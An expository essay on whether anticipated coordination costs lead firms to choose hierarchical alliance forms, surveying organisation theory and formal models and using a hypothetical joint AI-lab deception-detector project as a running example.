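# Do anticipated coordination costs push alliances toward hierarchy?

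## Alliance forms and the two reasons for choosing hierarchy

An alliance is a lasting agreement between independent firms to pool resources or do work together. Firms form alliances to share the risk of a large investment, to enter a market or to obtain technology they lack. The partners remain separate companies, so nobody has authority over both of them unless they agree to create it. They have to decide early on how much common authority to create and in what legal form.

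Economists have mostly argued that alliance partners accept a common authority because each fears that the other will cheat. Gulati and Singh (1998), in *The architecture of cooperation*, argued that partners also do so because work that crosses company boundaries is hard to coordinate. If close joint work needs a common authority even between honest partners, then AI companies considering joint safety research, for example, would need more than goodwill.

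### Three forms of alliance

In a contractual alliance, the partners are linked only by an agreement. Neither owns any part of the other, and staff stay on their own employer's payroll and answer to their own managers. The alliance has only the authority and procedures that the contract sets out. The contract may specify little more than who supplies what and by when, or it may include many of the clauses that Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012) mention in *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, which cover roles and responsibilities, contingency plans, channels for information and feedback, and conditions for renegotiating. A short contract is the cheapest way to run an alliance, while a detailed one requires lawyers' fees and considerable management attention to negotiate and enforce.

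In a minority equity alliance, the partners sign a contract and one also buys less than half of the other's shares, or each buys some of the other's. The investor gains when its partner does well and, depending on the terms, may get a seat on the partner's board, where it can watch and influence decisions. The stake ties up capital but does not create a common workforce or a manager for the joint project, so the partners still have to organise the daily work through the contract.

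An equity joint venture is a separate company that the partners own together to run their joint work. Sampson (2004), in *Organizational Choice in R&D Alliances*, describes what it adds to a contract. Directors from every parent company sit on a joint board, where they exchange information and can veto strategic decisions. People who work on the project often become employees of the venture, which gives the parents some say over their tasks and promotion. Disputes typically go to senior managers before any outsider. The partners have reason to settle them there because they have left many of their rights and duties unspecified, which would give a judge little basis for a ruling. A joint venture costs more to set up and administer than a contract, and the partners must commit capital that they may struggle to recover when they leave.

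Gulati and Singh rank alliance forms by the strength of their hierarchical controls, meaning the kinds of authority, standing procedures, incentives and dispute settlement found inside a firm. The joint venture ranks highest, but even there authority is limited. The venture's general manager can give orders to its staff but answers to a board on which each parent may be able to block decisions.

### Cooperation and coordination

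Hierarchy might help with either of two problems, which Gulati and colleagues call cooperation and coordination. Partners cooperate when they pursue a common goal and contribute and share the benefits as agreed. Cooperation fails when one of them shirks, takes more than its share, or uses a strong bargaining position to extract better terms partway through. In joint research the typical failure is leakage, in which a firm learns its partner's methods during the alliance and uses them in its own products, without payment and against the spirit of the agreement. Sampson cites 1989 work by Gary Hamel and colleagues, who found that firms benefit from learning as much as they can from their partners while limiting what the partners can learn from them. The worry that a partner will behave this way is called an appropriation concern.

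Coordination means making the partners' actions fit together. Two firms with identical interests still have to decide who does what, when and in which format. They may leave out a necessary task, do it at the wrong time, or produce two halves that do not go together. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, give an example from inside a single company. A production unit needs its materials at particular points in the schedule. If the purchasing unit's deliveries do not match that schedule, the damage may be as great as if nothing had arrived, even though neither unit has cheated or gained.

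Gulati and colleagues trace failures of this sort mainly to limits of attention and foresight. People who divide up a task tend to underestimate how much its parts depend on one another. Partners from different industries or countries may disagree about which of those dependencies matter. A firm's routines can also be slow to change, even when everyone involved agrees they should. Coordination costs are the costs of dividing the work, exchanging information and fitting the parts together, and they arise even when the partners are honest.

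Trust and ease of coordination tend to grow together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Firms that have worked together before usually trust each other more, and they also know each other's habits. If they choose a less hierarchical alliance, either the trust or the familiarity could explain the choice.

"Complete trust" in the opening question therefore has to mean more than belief in a partner's honesty. A firm may sign in good faith, then take on too much other work and neglect the alliance. In 2009, Alain Verbeke and Nathan Greidanus proposed the term "bounded reliability" to cover both such lapses and deliberate deceit. Such a lapse is still a failure of cooperation, because the partner has not contributed what it promised. The economists' phrase "coordination failure" can also mislead. As Gulati and colleagues point out, economic research under that name often deals with parties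 who hold back resources from an effort that would benefit them all, which this literature calls a cooperation problem.

### How tasks depend on one another

How much coordination a project needs depends on how its parts are connected. The standard classification of these connections comes from James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967), a study of how organisations arrange their work. Suppose two AI companies set out to study how to detect deception by language models.

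In the first year, each company runs the same tests on its own models and enters the results in a shared table. Thompson calls this pooled interdependence, meaning that both parties contribute to a common result but no work passes between them. Rules are enough to manage it, according to *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020). Once the companies have agreed on the tests and the table's format, they can largely ignore each other until the end.

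In the second year, one company trains a set of deceptive models and gives them to the other, which uses them to build a detector. The interdependence is now sequential, because one company's output is the other's input and work flows in only one direction. A delay at the first company holds up the second, so the companies need a schedule as well as rules.

By the third year, the detector works well enough that its mistakes are worth studying. The first company studies the deception it missed and trains new models to deceive in those ways. The second company then has to rebuild the detector, which makes different mistakes, and the cycle repeats. This is reciprocal interdependence, in which each side's output returns to it altered by the other. Joint work of this kind is tightly coupled. The partners can't plan months ahead for what either will need, so they have to keep sharing what they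 find and changing their own work in response, which Thompson called mutual adjustment.

The companies in this example chose the form of their alliance before the first year began. Raveendran and colleagues observe that people often do not fully know how tasks will depend on one another until they do them. Partners can therefore act only on the coordination costs they anticipate, and an agreement that suited the shared table may be a poor fit for the third year.

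In Thompson's propositions, as listed by Nickols (2019) in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, organisations group positions to keep coordination costs down. They deal with reciprocal interdependence first, putting the people concerned next to one another in a small local group with a degree of autonomy. They deal with sequential links next and use standard rules for what remains. Where reciprocal work still crosses departments, Thompson expected a task force or project group. Strikingly little of this involves stronger orders from above, even for reciprocal interdependence, the most demanding kind. But Thompson was writing about units of one organisation, in which some manager already has the power to redraw departments and appoint the task force. Two allied firms have no such manager. His propositions explain well why reciprocal work has high coordination costs, but they leave open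 who should bring people together when they have different employers.

Thompson's types also give only a ranking. Victor and Blackburn quote an earlier objection by Joseph McCann and Jay Galbraith, who asked whether three pooled links amount to more or less than one reciprocal link. Their own proposal was to split what a unit stands to gain or lose into a part that depends on its own action alone (R), a part that depends on the other unit's action alone (F), and a part that depends on how the two actions combine (B). The unit's dependence is then

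(F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²),

which runs from 0 for a fully independent unit to 1 for a fully dependent one. Pooled work involves only R. Sequential work adds F, and reciprocal work adds B. The need to coordinate comes in with B, because only then does a unit's best action change with what the other unit does.

The measure also separates interdependence from conflict, which Thompson had expected to rise together. Victor and Blackburn give the example of a sales manager and a credit manager who each decide whether to approve an order. Each manager's own decision has a weight of 6 and the other's a weight of 3, so the formula gives each a dependence of 9/45, or 0.2. If the customer is doubtful, the sales manager wants to approve the order and the credit manager wants to refuse it, but both want to approve a reliable customer's order. Their dependence is 0.2 in both cases. The coordination argument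 relies on this distinction because it concerns partners who depend heavily on each other but have no conflict.

### The transaction cost account

The coordination argument supplements an older one, which explains forms of organisation by the costs of making and enforcing agreements. Transaction cost theory assumes that people cannot foresee everything, so every contract has gaps, and that some people will exploit those gaps through opportunism, which means pursuing their own interest by deceit or by breaking the spirit of an agreement. The theory needs only a few people to be opportunistic, provided that nobody can tell in advance who they are. Hennart (1988), in *A transactions costs theory of equity joint ventures*, reasoned that one type of joint venture arises when the partners cannot sell each other the use of certain assets through an ordinary market, and when buying the other firm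 outright would bring heavy management costs. Gary Pisano (1989) and Oxley (1997), in *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances*, studied the choice of form in technology alliances, where a partner's conduct is hard to monitor and know-how leaks easily. On this account, shared ownership protects the partners because each has invested money that it could lose if the venture collapsed, each can monitor the venture through the board, and the partners divide the profits according to their shareholdings.

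If that were the only reason for choosing hierarchy, the answer to the opening question would be no. *Transaction Cost Theory*, a 2020 survey by Hennart, Silverman and two colleagues, states that governance "would play no role" if everybody always kept their promises. Honest parties could sign a simple agreement and work things out as events unfolded. This argument assumes that working things out takes no effort. That is nearly true for the two companies in the first year of their project, but by the third year it takes up much of the effort, and the partners' honesty does not reduce the number of things they have to tell each other.

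Sampson sets out a rival, knowledge-based view, in which firms have advantages even when partners are honest. People in one firm share a vocabulary and ways of working, so they can share complex knowledge more easily. Employees can also follow a manager's instructions based on a colleague's expertise without having to learn it themselves. And a firm can reassign tasks without renegotiating a contract.

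### Hierarchical controls and shared ownership

Much of this literature still doesn't separate the question of whether coordination calls for hierarchical controls from the question of whether it calls for shared ownership. A joint venture provides both the controls and the ownership, and researchers can find out an alliance's legal form far more easily than they can find out who decides what inside it.

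Common authority and common property can each exist without the other. Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1985 that contracts can reproduce the main elements of hierarchy, and Gulati and colleagues accept the point. Two companies could agree by contract that a steering committee may change the work plan, that both will follow its decisions and that a named arbitrator will break any deadlock. This would give them a fairly strong common authority without common property. Conversely, two parents that own a venture equally, each with a veto, may find that it cannot make any important decisions. Hennart has long made a similar distinction, repeated in his survey with Silverman, between hierarchy as a mechanism for organising work by instruction and markets, firms and alliances as institutions that mix instruction with prices in varying proportions. Calling an alliance a "joint venture" therefore does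 not show how much it relies on each.

Partners who trusted each other completely would not need equity as a pledge of good behaviour. They might still want someone to set priorities, a dedicated staff and a standard way of handling changes, but a contract can provide much of that. Coordination alone would justify shared ownership only if ownership provided something that contracts provide badly, and if that benefit were worth the extra capital and the cost of getting out. The most likely benefits of this kind are a single employer for the people doing the work and the freedom to change their tasks without renegotiating.

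Coordination may not always require controls. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can follow the convention of steering to the right, without a traffic officer to direct them. Gulati and colleagues take this example from game theory, and they add that much coordination in alliances comes from shared professional norms, or from managers on each side who know one another and improvise. They leave open whether formal hierarchy or looser structures work better for alliances with heavy coordination needs.

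## The argument that interdependent tasks call for hierarchy

The argument that Gulati and Singh made about coordination costs has five steps, each with its own premise.

1. Partners divide the work, and each then depends on what the other does. The premise is that they bring different things to the alliance and that these are worth more in combination.
2. Interdependence and uncertainty increase the information that partners have to exchange and act on during the work. The premise is that people have limited attention and cannot settle everything in an initial plan.
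3. Partners foresee this burden when they design the alliance. The premise is that whoever negotiates the agreement understands the task well enough to estimate it.
4. Hierarchical controls lighten the burden. The premise is that authority and standing procedures handle information and decisions more cheaply than discussion between equals.
5. Partners who expect higher coordination costs therefore choose more hierarchical forms. The premise is that the controls save more than they cost and that nothing cheaper would do the job.

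This argument applies even if both partners are honest, and in one respect it conflicts with the older account. The more the partners' resources differ, the more each needs the other, which gives both a reason to behave well. But Gulati and colleagues point out that such partners also have more specialised tasks and more trouble understanding each other's contributions. Large differences between partners should therefore reduce the risk of cheating but raise coordination costs.

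Dividing work creates some interdependence almost by definition, but partners can influence how much. They can split a project into modules and agree on an interface, a fixed description of what each module must supply to the others. Each partner then needs to know only the interface. *The Firm as a Coordination System* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2014) explains that this works less well for innovative projects, where nobody knows the pattern of dependencies beforehand or the pattern keeps changing. The argument for hierarchy therefore applies mainly to work that partners cannot divide into modules with a fixed interface.

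The premise about foresight is the weakest of the five. Gulati and colleagues attribute many coordination failures to people not noticing dependencies, and people who overlook a dependency when they divide the work will probably overlook it when they choose a legal form. The choice may also fall to the wrong people, since senior managers and lawyers tend to handle commitments and contracts, while more junior managers and staff often work out the detailed coordination. Gulati and colleagues find that partners commonly neglect coordination early in an alliance and have to improvise once the work starts.

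Transaction cost theory has a similar difficulty. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, cite Gregory Dow's objection that economists use people's limited rationality to explain why contracts have gaps, then assume that the same people choose rationally among forms of governance. But neither theory requires perfect foresight. Managers who have run similar projects may know that a new one will need constant adjustment without knowing which adjustments. That would be enough to produce a loose link between expected coordination costs and hierarchy, even if managers made many mistakes in individual cases.

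### Information and the number of links

The claim that interdependence creates an information burden comes from the information-processing view of organisations, which Jay Galbraith developed in the 1970s. Galbraith defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. The larger the difference, the more people have to find out and decide while doing the work. Michael Tushman and David Nadler added in 1978 that structures differ in how much information they can handle, and that an organisation performs best when its capacity matches its needs. Too little capacity leads to delays and errors, and too much wastes time and money.

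A centre might help because it reduces the number of links partners need. If five partners all deal directly with each other, they need 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links. If one of them acts as the centre and the others deal only with it, they need 4. In general, n partners need n(n − 1)/2 direct links but only n − 1 links through a centre, so ten partners would need 45 links without a centre and 9 with one.

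For an alliance of two firms, both formulas give one link. The saving appears only when the count includes the teams or people inside the firms. If each firm has five teams, and any team may need to consult any team in the other firm, 25 links connect the firms. A joint coordinator in touch with every team would need 10 links.

The count leaves out how many messages each link has to carry. Suppose each of the five partners sends every other partner one message a week, about business that concerns only the two of them. With direct links, that makes 20 messages, and each partner sends or receives 8 of them. If one partner acts as the centre, the 12 messages among the other four have to travel twice, which raises the total to 32, and the centre handles every one. A centre does much better when everybody needs the same news, because it can take in four reports and send out four summaries, making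 8 messages instead of 20.

Tightly coupled work produces many exchanges between particular pairs of partners, such as a question about one result or a request to change one component. A centre that has to relay all of them can become overloaded just when coordination is most needed. Its summaries may also lose details, and everyone has to wait when it is busy. Counting a link between every pair also exaggerates the burden of direct contact, because in most projects some pairs have nothing to discuss.

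A centre can pass on messages without authority, as a secretary or a shared database does. Authority saves further effort only if the centre also makes decisions, because the other partners can then act on an instruction without learning all the information behind it.

Galbraith expected senior managers to become overloaded as more unforeseen problems reached them, and he did not conclude that more uncertainty calls for more hierarchy. His remedies included more slack in schedules, groups with self-contained tasks, better information systems and direct contact between people who share a problem. Tushman and Nadler likewise thought that densely connected networks were less prone to overload than networks that depend on a few people. Gulati and colleagues cite both works, along with Thompson's, for the point that stricter authority and more formal rules are not enough by themselves. The information-processing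 view therefore gives good support to the claim that interdependence raises coordination costs, but much weaker support to the claim that hierarchy is the remedy.

### What hierarchy does for honest partners

Gulati and Singh took their account of hierarchy from a 1985 essay by Stinchcombe, first published in a book about Norwegian offshore oil projects and republished as *Organizing Information Outside The Firm* (1990). The account has five elements: command and authority, incentives, standard operating procedures, dispute resolution, and non-market pricing. Each can restrain a partner who would otherwise cheat. The coordination argument requires that at least some of them also be useful to partners who would not cheat.

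Authority is useful when several options are acceptable and everyone has to adopt the same one, because making a choice then matters more than which option is chosen. A manager whom Srikanth and Puranam interviewed described a long quarrel among software staff over two ways of organising a data warehouse. The manager compared the two, chose one and told the staff there would be "no more arguing about it", whether or not the choice was technically right.

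Standard procedures settle recurring questions in advance, so people can predict what their colleagues will do without asking. Srikanth and Puranam's sample included nine projects that were spread over several sites, had strong dependencies between the sites and lacked uniform coding procedures. All nine had coordination problems. In one, programmers in the United States and Brazil worked for the same firm but kept misunderstanding each other. A new manager brought key Brazilian staff to the United States to agree on a single process, which did not have to be the best available as long as everyone used it. The manager then made sure the American staff followed it, and the project recovered.

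Dispute resolution is useful because honest people can disagree about what they have promised. Love, in *On the Opportunism-Independent Theory of the Firm*, takes this point from the economist Richard Langlois, who argued that when the future is very uncertain, even parties who trust each other in almost every respect may hold irreconcilable views of their obligations. An agreed route of appeal, from project staff to senior managers and perhaps to an arbitrator, lets them get a decision while it can still affect the work, without accusing each other of bad faith.

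Non-market pricing means paying by a rule instead of negotiating a price, for example by reimbursing a partner's costs. When partners change a task under a fixed-price agreement, they have to work out a new price, which even honest partners may need weeks to estimate. If one partner reimburses the other's costs instead, they can change the work immediately and calculate the bill afterwards. This arrangement is more attractive when the partners are honest, because the one who pays relies on the other to report its costs accurately.

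Incentives help least with coordination, because honest staff do not need a bonus to keep a promise. They may still be unsure which deadline to put first when the alliance and their own employer both want something by Friday. A performance target can make the priority clear, but a written list of priorities would work almost as well.

This unevenness affects how to read Gulati and Singh's ranking of alliance forms, because joint ventures rank highest partly for their shared profits, which are the feature honest partners need least.

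### Could honest partners get the same coordination by contract?

The strongest objection to the coordination argument comes from a debate about why firms exist. In *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm*, Conner and Prahalad (1996) argued that knowledge can matter more than opportunism in the choice between organising work inside a firm and buying it on the market. They relied on two of the advantages in the knowledge-based view that Sampson describes. Employees can follow instructions without learning the knowledge behind them, which Conner and Prahalad called knowledge substitution, and a manager can reassign employees without a new contract. Kogut and Zander (1992, 1996) put more weight on what people in a firm share, including a language and an identity.

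Love traces the idea of knowledge substitution to Harold Demsetz, who called it "direction". Specialised knowledge takes a lot of effort to learn, and much of it is hard to write down and sell. A specialist can still make it useful to others by telling them what to do. Demsetz wrote that direction "substitutes for education", and he explicitly set opportunism aside in this argument.

Nicolai Foss objected in *Knowledge-based approaches to the theory of the firm* (1996) that one cannot say much about why firms exist without bringing in opportunism or moral hazard, the tendency to take less care or make less effort when others cannot observe it. He argued that honest people who owned their own equipment could work in the same building, develop a common language and establish good routines together without merging into one firm. In *More Critical Comments on Knowledge-Based Theories of the Firm*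 (1996), he added that Kogut and Zander had in effect explained firms by people's preference for working in them, and that Conner and Prahalad had equated the firm with an employment contract and neglected the ownership of assets.

The same reply applies to direction, because an honest specialist can sell instructions and an honest client can promise to follow them. Love notes that Demsetz himself allowed for direction by contract where it was efficient.

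A small game from Foss and Klein shows how honesty can make hierarchy unnecessary. Players A and B can choose a safe arrangement that gives each of them 2, or a better one that gives A 4 and B only 1. The second is worth 5 in total instead of 4, but B will refuse it unless A hands over more than 1, and A gains only if the transfer is less than 2. If B cannot rely on A to pay, they stay with the safe arrangement. If A always keeps promises, a promise to pay is enough for B to accept the better arrangement.

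But the players in this game already know every option and what each is worth, so, as Foss and Klein acknowledge, they can never be surprised. Partners in tightly coupled work spend much of their effort finding out what the options are, so players who start with that knowledge have already done most of the coordination. Foss and Klein also acknowledge that the modern theory of the firm generally ignores many kinds of coordination problem and concentrates on incentives, although they doubt that its critics have produced a convincing alternative.

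Foss's objection is also limited to explanations of why firms exist. He accepted that knowledge could help to explain where their boundaries lie. In *Capabilities and the Theory of the Firm* (1996), he suggested that an account based on firms' differing abilities, without relying on moral hazard, might become a distinct theory of economic organisation. Gulati and Singh's question is closer to the one about boundaries, since the firms in an alliance already exist and have to decide how to connect parts of their work.

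Even if Foss is right, his objection counts only against joint ownership, because honest partners who sign a contract letting a coordinator assign tasks have still created hierarchical controls. Firms do write such contracts. *Managerial Contracting*, a preliminary study of business agreements, identifies eighteen elements of hierarchy that firms include in their agreements.

It remains uncertain whether authority under a contract works as well as an employer's authority. Srikanth and Puranam provide some evidence from interviews with 32 managers about 60 offshore software projects, which involved one or more firms at one or more sites. They found that people at a single site coordinated the same way within and between firms, because they talked face to face in both cases.

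Across sites, teams on 18 of the 22 projects run by a single firm tried to use common tools, such as code repositories, that let programmers see each other's changes without asking. In 19 of the 20 projects that involved several firms, the firms used different tools. They coordinated in person by stationing some of the supplier's staff alongside the client's, even though keeping them there was expensive.

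Srikanth and Puranam attribute this difference mainly to the lack of a common authority that could choose and enforce a procedure. One joint project spent four months developing a shared method and training people to use it. A manager on the same project had contractual authority over the client's programmers on project matters but hardly ever used it. The programmers' careers still depended on someone else, and when she had a criticism, she took it to their own manager and hoped that he or she would act.

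This is the best reason in the debate to think a common employer provides something that contracts provide badly. However, it does not test partners with identical interests, because changing tools and procedures cost some firms more than others, which gave them reason to resist each other's choices. The firms also found a substitute for common authority by putting people in the same room.

### Williamson's answer

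Oliver Williamson, the main developer of transaction cost theory, denied that the theory neglected coordination. In 1991 he described adaptation to changing circumstances as the central problem of economic organisation. Firms can make some adaptations separately, as when each buys less of a material whose price has risen. Others benefit no one unless several parties change together, and Williamson thought hierarchy handled these coordinated adaptations better than markets did. Reciprocal interdependence could then simply be a situation that often requires coordinated adaptation, in which case Gulati and Singh would have renamed an existing part of the theory.

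The two accounts overlap but explain the difficulty differently. In Williamson's theory, independent firms adapt together badly because each pushes for the change that suits it best and may misrepresent the facts to get it. If they were all reliably honest, they would not need hierarchy, because they could agree to what he called a general clause, a promise to disclose everything relevant and to act for their joint benefit whenever something unexpected happened.

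A general clause gives the partners a common aim but not a plan. Suppose two AI companies are building a deception detector together and it suddenly begins to fail. One team wants to freeze the test models until it finds the fault. The other wants to train new models because it suspects the old ones are causing the failure. Each team has disclosed all it knows and sincerely believes its proposal is better for the project. Both have complied with the general clause, but they still need a way to choose, such as a project leader, a vote or a coin toss.

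Partners who only need to agree can use any rule they both accept in advance, such as a coin toss, so they may need very little authority. A leader is worth having if choices are frequent, require judgement, or affect one another in ways that somebody has to track. All three conditions are likely in tightly coupled work, but interdependence alone does not guarantee them, and they can be checked case by case.

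Love gives another example of a hold-up without deceit. A delay in obtaining a crucial component may cause such large losses that a firm prefers to make the component itself, even if suppliers are numerous and honest. The example is persuasive if owning the production line lets the firm change priorities within hours. But an honest supplier could also promise to put the firm's orders first, in which case ownership would add little.

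Love's version of a world without opportunism excludes systematic deceit but still allows people to pursue their own interests at others' expense. Some of the friction there would come from hard bargaining, which partners who trusted each other completely would not face. For those partners, the case for hierarchy has to rest on honest disagreement and the effort of exchanging information.

If Williamson is right, partners whose interests are closely aligned will adapt willingly, so greater interdependence should hardly affect their choice of form. Gulati and Singh's argument implies that greater interdependence should still push these partners toward hierarchical controls.

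### The 2012 restatement

Gulati returned to the subject in 2012 with Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, this time treating hierarchy as one of several remedies for coordination failure. They sorted these remedies into structural, institutional and relational ones. They called the risk of unforeseen coordination costs, and of partners failing to make their actions fit together, "operational risk". They contrasted it with "relational risk", the risk that a partner will contribute less or claim more than expected.

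Structural remedies include the hierarchical controls of the 1998 argument. A joint venture or a detailed contract can establish who decides, set procedures and spare people from having to think about everything at once. But somebody has to design a structure that suits the task, the technology, both partners' strategies and the likely changes in each, and the limits on attention that make hierarchy useful also make it hard to design well. Gulati and colleagues concede that alliance managers may not be able to work out such a design.

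Institutional remedies are shared conventions, vocabularies and values, many of which people learn from their profession before the alliance begins. Two engineers who measure performance the same way and mean the same thing by "finished" can coordinate with little discussion. Such habits are hard to create within an alliance, because its staff identify with a parent company as well as the joint project and answer to more than one authority.

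Relational remedies depend on people who know each other and sort out problems as they arise. Partners can encourage this by choosing staff carefully, appointing liaisons and giving them regular chances to meet without a rigid agenda. But this approach relies on a few people who have limited time and attention and may fail to bridge the differences between two company cultures.

If all three kinds of remedy work, high expected coordination costs create a greater need for coordination, which partners may meet without hierarchy. Two laboratories whose researchers trained together and already use the same software may need few formal controls even for highly interdependent work. Partners who trust each other are also well placed to use relational remedies. Gulati and colleagues suspect that strong trust with weak coordination is generally a better basis for an alliance than the reverse, because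 trusting partners will work harder to fix practical problems.

Hierarchy may also create the common habits that later make it less necessary. In Srikanth and Puranam's software projects, people within one firm could rely on shared procedures partly because a manager had once imposed them. An alliance might therefore need a strong coordinator in its first year and a much weaker one in its third, unless its tasks become more interdependent.

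The 1998 article treated the two reasons for hierarchy, coordination costs and appropriation concerns, as separate influences whose effects add up. By 2012, Gulati and colleagues thought it more realistic that each affects the other. For instance, strict rules against leakage can prevent researchers from sharing what they need to fit their work together. A joint venture may ease both problems by giving staff a defined place to exchange information while keeping the parents' other projects out of view.

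Poor coordination can destroy trust. A partner that delivers late because the joint schedule was badly designed may appear to be shirking. Gulati and colleagues warn that if the other side responds by holding back staff or information, the coordination failure can become a real failure of cooperation.

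## Formal models of coordination with and without central authority

In a formal model, economists can give partners identical interests and then test whether a central authority still improves the outcome. Real alliances rarely allow such a clean comparison, because partners who trust each other usually also know each other's habits.

### A worked example with two labs

The following example is invented. Two AI labs are building a deception detector, and each has to decide how strict its half should be. Lab 1 has a local condition t₁, which is +1 if its own models call for a strict detector and −1 if they call for a lenient one. Lab 2 has a condition t₂ of the same kind. The two conditions are independent, and both values are equally likely. Lab i chooses a strictness dᵢ, which can be any number, and loses

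(dᵢ − tᵢ)² + k(d₁ − d₂)².

The first term is the cost of a setting that does not suit the lab's own models. The second is the cost of a mismatch between the two halves, where k is the importance of matching. Both labs bear this second cost, so it counts twice in their total loss. The first case is k = 1.

A centre with no information about either lab can do no better than to set both halves to 0. The halves then match, but each is 1 away from its own lab's condition, so the total loss is 2.00.

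If the labs decide separately without talking, each expects the other's setting to average 0, so it chooses a setting halfway between its own condition and 0, at t/(1 + k). Each lab loses 0.25 because its setting doesn't match its condition. Half the time the labs' conditions differ, which puts their settings 1 apart, and each lab loses another 1, or 0.50 on average. The expected total loss is 2 × 0.75 = 1.50, so even labs that don't talk do better than a centre that doesn't know their conditions.

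If the labs tell each other their conditions and these agree, both choose the same setting and lose nothing. If the conditions differ, one lab chooses x and the other −x. When each minimises its own loss, x = 1/(1 + 2k), which is 1/3 for k = 1. Each lab then loses (2/3)² from poor fit and (2/3)² from the mismatch, for a total of 1.78 across both labs. The conditions differ half the time, so the expected total loss is 0.89.

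An informed centre would count the mismatch for both labs and choose x = 1/(1 + 4k), or 1/5, which lowers the expected total to 0.80. Informed labs that both wanted the lowest total would choose the same settings without a centre.

| Arrangement | Expected total loss, k = 1 | Expected total loss, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre that knows nothing | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Labs that do not talk, each minimising its own loss | 1.50 | 1.92 |
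| Labs that do not talk, both minimising the total | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Labs that share information, each minimising its own loss | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Informed centre, or informed labs minimising the total | 0.80 | 0.94 |

For self-interested labs, communication alone closes 87% of the gap between silence and the best possible result when k = 1, and 95% when k = 4. Authority then adds only 0.09 when k = 1 and 0.05 when k = 4, by correcting the incentive each lab has to ignore the harm its choice does to the other. The gain from authority therefore shrinks as matching becomes more important, the opposite of what one would expect from Gulati and Singh's argument.

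Their argument is stronger when the labs cannot talk to each other. Suppose both labs want the lowest total and each can report only to a centre, which sometimes receives the wrong information. When k = 1, the centre does better than the labs would without communicating if its information about each condition is correct more than about 87% of the time. When k = 4, 73% is enough. Closer coupling therefore makes a less accurate centre worth having, provided the labs can reach the centre more easily than they can reach each other.

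But the centre could also pass on what it hears and leave the decisions to the labs. Economists, following Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, call a group whose members share one goal but have different information a team. If every member receives all the reports a centre would receive, and they have agreed how to use them, each can work out and follow the instruction the centre would have given. The team can therefore do at least as well as it would under the centre, and possibly better, because each member also knows its own condition first-hand.

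This result assumes that partners can send and understand reports without effort or expense. But as Demsetz argued about direction, an instruction may be far shorter than the information behind it. Authority can therefore help partners with identical interests only where communication is laborious, expensive, slow or incomplete.

### Managers who exaggerate

The example simplifies the model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008). In that model, two divisions of a company each have a local condition and a decision to make, with the same two kinds of loss. Each manager gives a weight λ to their own division's profits and 1 − λ to the other's. The weight λ ranges from 1/2, for a manager who cares equally about both divisions, to 1, for one who cares only about their own. Headquarters wants to maximize total profit but observes neither condition.

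The company can commit in advance only to who will make the decisions, not to how the managers' reports will be used, and the managers can say whatever they like without penalty. Under decentralisation, the managers send their reports to each other and then decide separately, whereas under centralisation they send them to headquarters, which makes both decisions.

Managers exaggerate under both arrangements. Headquarters wants the two decisions closer together than either manager does, so a manager who needs a moderately strict setting has reason to ask for a very strict one. A manager dealing with the other division also exaggerates to bring that division's decision closer to his or her own. The listener knows this and discounts the report. In equilibrium, a manager reveals only the range in which the local condition lies, and the ranges are wider for more extreme conditions.

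With entirely selfish managers and k = 1, a manager whose condition is 1 would like headquarters to believe it is 1.5 and the other manager to believe it is 3. When k = 4, these figures become 1.8 and 2.25. A higher k means that matching is more important, so headquarters compromises more and a manager has to exaggerate more to have the same effect. The other manager becomes more willing to adjust, which weakens the motive to exaggerate to them. Reports to headquarters therefore become less informative as k rises, while reports between divisions become more informative. Reports to headquarters are always at least as informative as those between divisions, but the difference eventually disappears.

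This is why decentralisation can outperform centralisation even when coordination matters greatly. Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralisation is better for any finite k above zero if λ is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61). Centralisation is better only if the managers are more biased than that and coordination is important enough.

Near full alignment, however, the choice makes very little difference. If managers give 60% of the weight to their own division, k = 1, and local conditions vary as much as those of the two labs, the model's expected loss is 0.839 under decentralisation and 0.843 under centralisation. If managers are entirely selfish, the losses are 1.00 and 0.92, so centralisation has a more noticeable advantage.

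The order of decisions also matters. If one manager decides first, that manager can suit local conditions and leave the other to adjust, which gives the second manager more reason to exaggerate beforehand. Centralisation then performs better for any degree of bias once coordination is important enough, although decentralisation still performs better for any given k if the bias is small enough. Sequential decisions can therefore favour centralisation more than simultaneous ones do, contrary to what one would expect from Thompson's ranking of interdependence.

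If λ is exactly 1/2, the managers' interests are fully aligned, so they tell the truth and both structures achieve the best possible result. The model then gives no reason to prefer hierarchy. Alonso and colleagues add that a company able to set λ by contract would always choose 1/2, and its structure would then not matter.

They offer General Motors as an informal illustration. Before 1918, its division managers received a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the whole company performed. The company later introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to overall profit. In 1923, its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a technical committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, while the divisions kept authority over their own work. Sloan thought the bonus plan was almost as important as the system of coordination in making decentralisation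 work. The example fits the model, but it cannot separate the effect of better communication from that of better incentives.

The model also makes hierarchy look too favourable for alliances, because it assumes that headquarters maximises total profit. On a joint venture's board, each parent's directors may favour that parent. The board could then have the disadvantages of distance without the neutrality that makes headquarters useful in the model.

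### Two firms choosing a standard

Hart and Holmstrom (2008), in *A Theory of Firm Scope*, studied a different obstacle. In their model, two firms can adopt a common standard only if both agree. Each firm's manager enjoys private benefits, such as independence or work with a familiar technology, which a common standard reduces even if it raises profits.

If the firms are separate, each manager considers only the profit and private benefits of their own firm. Either can veto a standard that would be worthwhile for the two firms together, so separate firms coordinate too little. If they merge under an outside boss, the boss considers the profits of both but gives too little weight to the managers' private benefits, so the merged firm coordinates too much.

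The model also assumes that people "shade" when they do not get the decision they feel entitled to. They do what the agreement requires but withhold goodwill and extra effort, which causes damage equal to a fixed fraction of what they feel they have lost.

In an invented example, a standard would raise firm A's profit by 7 and reduce its manager's private benefits by 1. It would leave firm B's profit unchanged and reduce its manager's private benefits by 2. The standard would produce a net gain of 4, but B refuses because it would lose. After a merger, the boss sees a profit gain of 7 and imposes the standard. The managers lose a total of 3, and if they shade by half of that, the net gain falls to 2.5.

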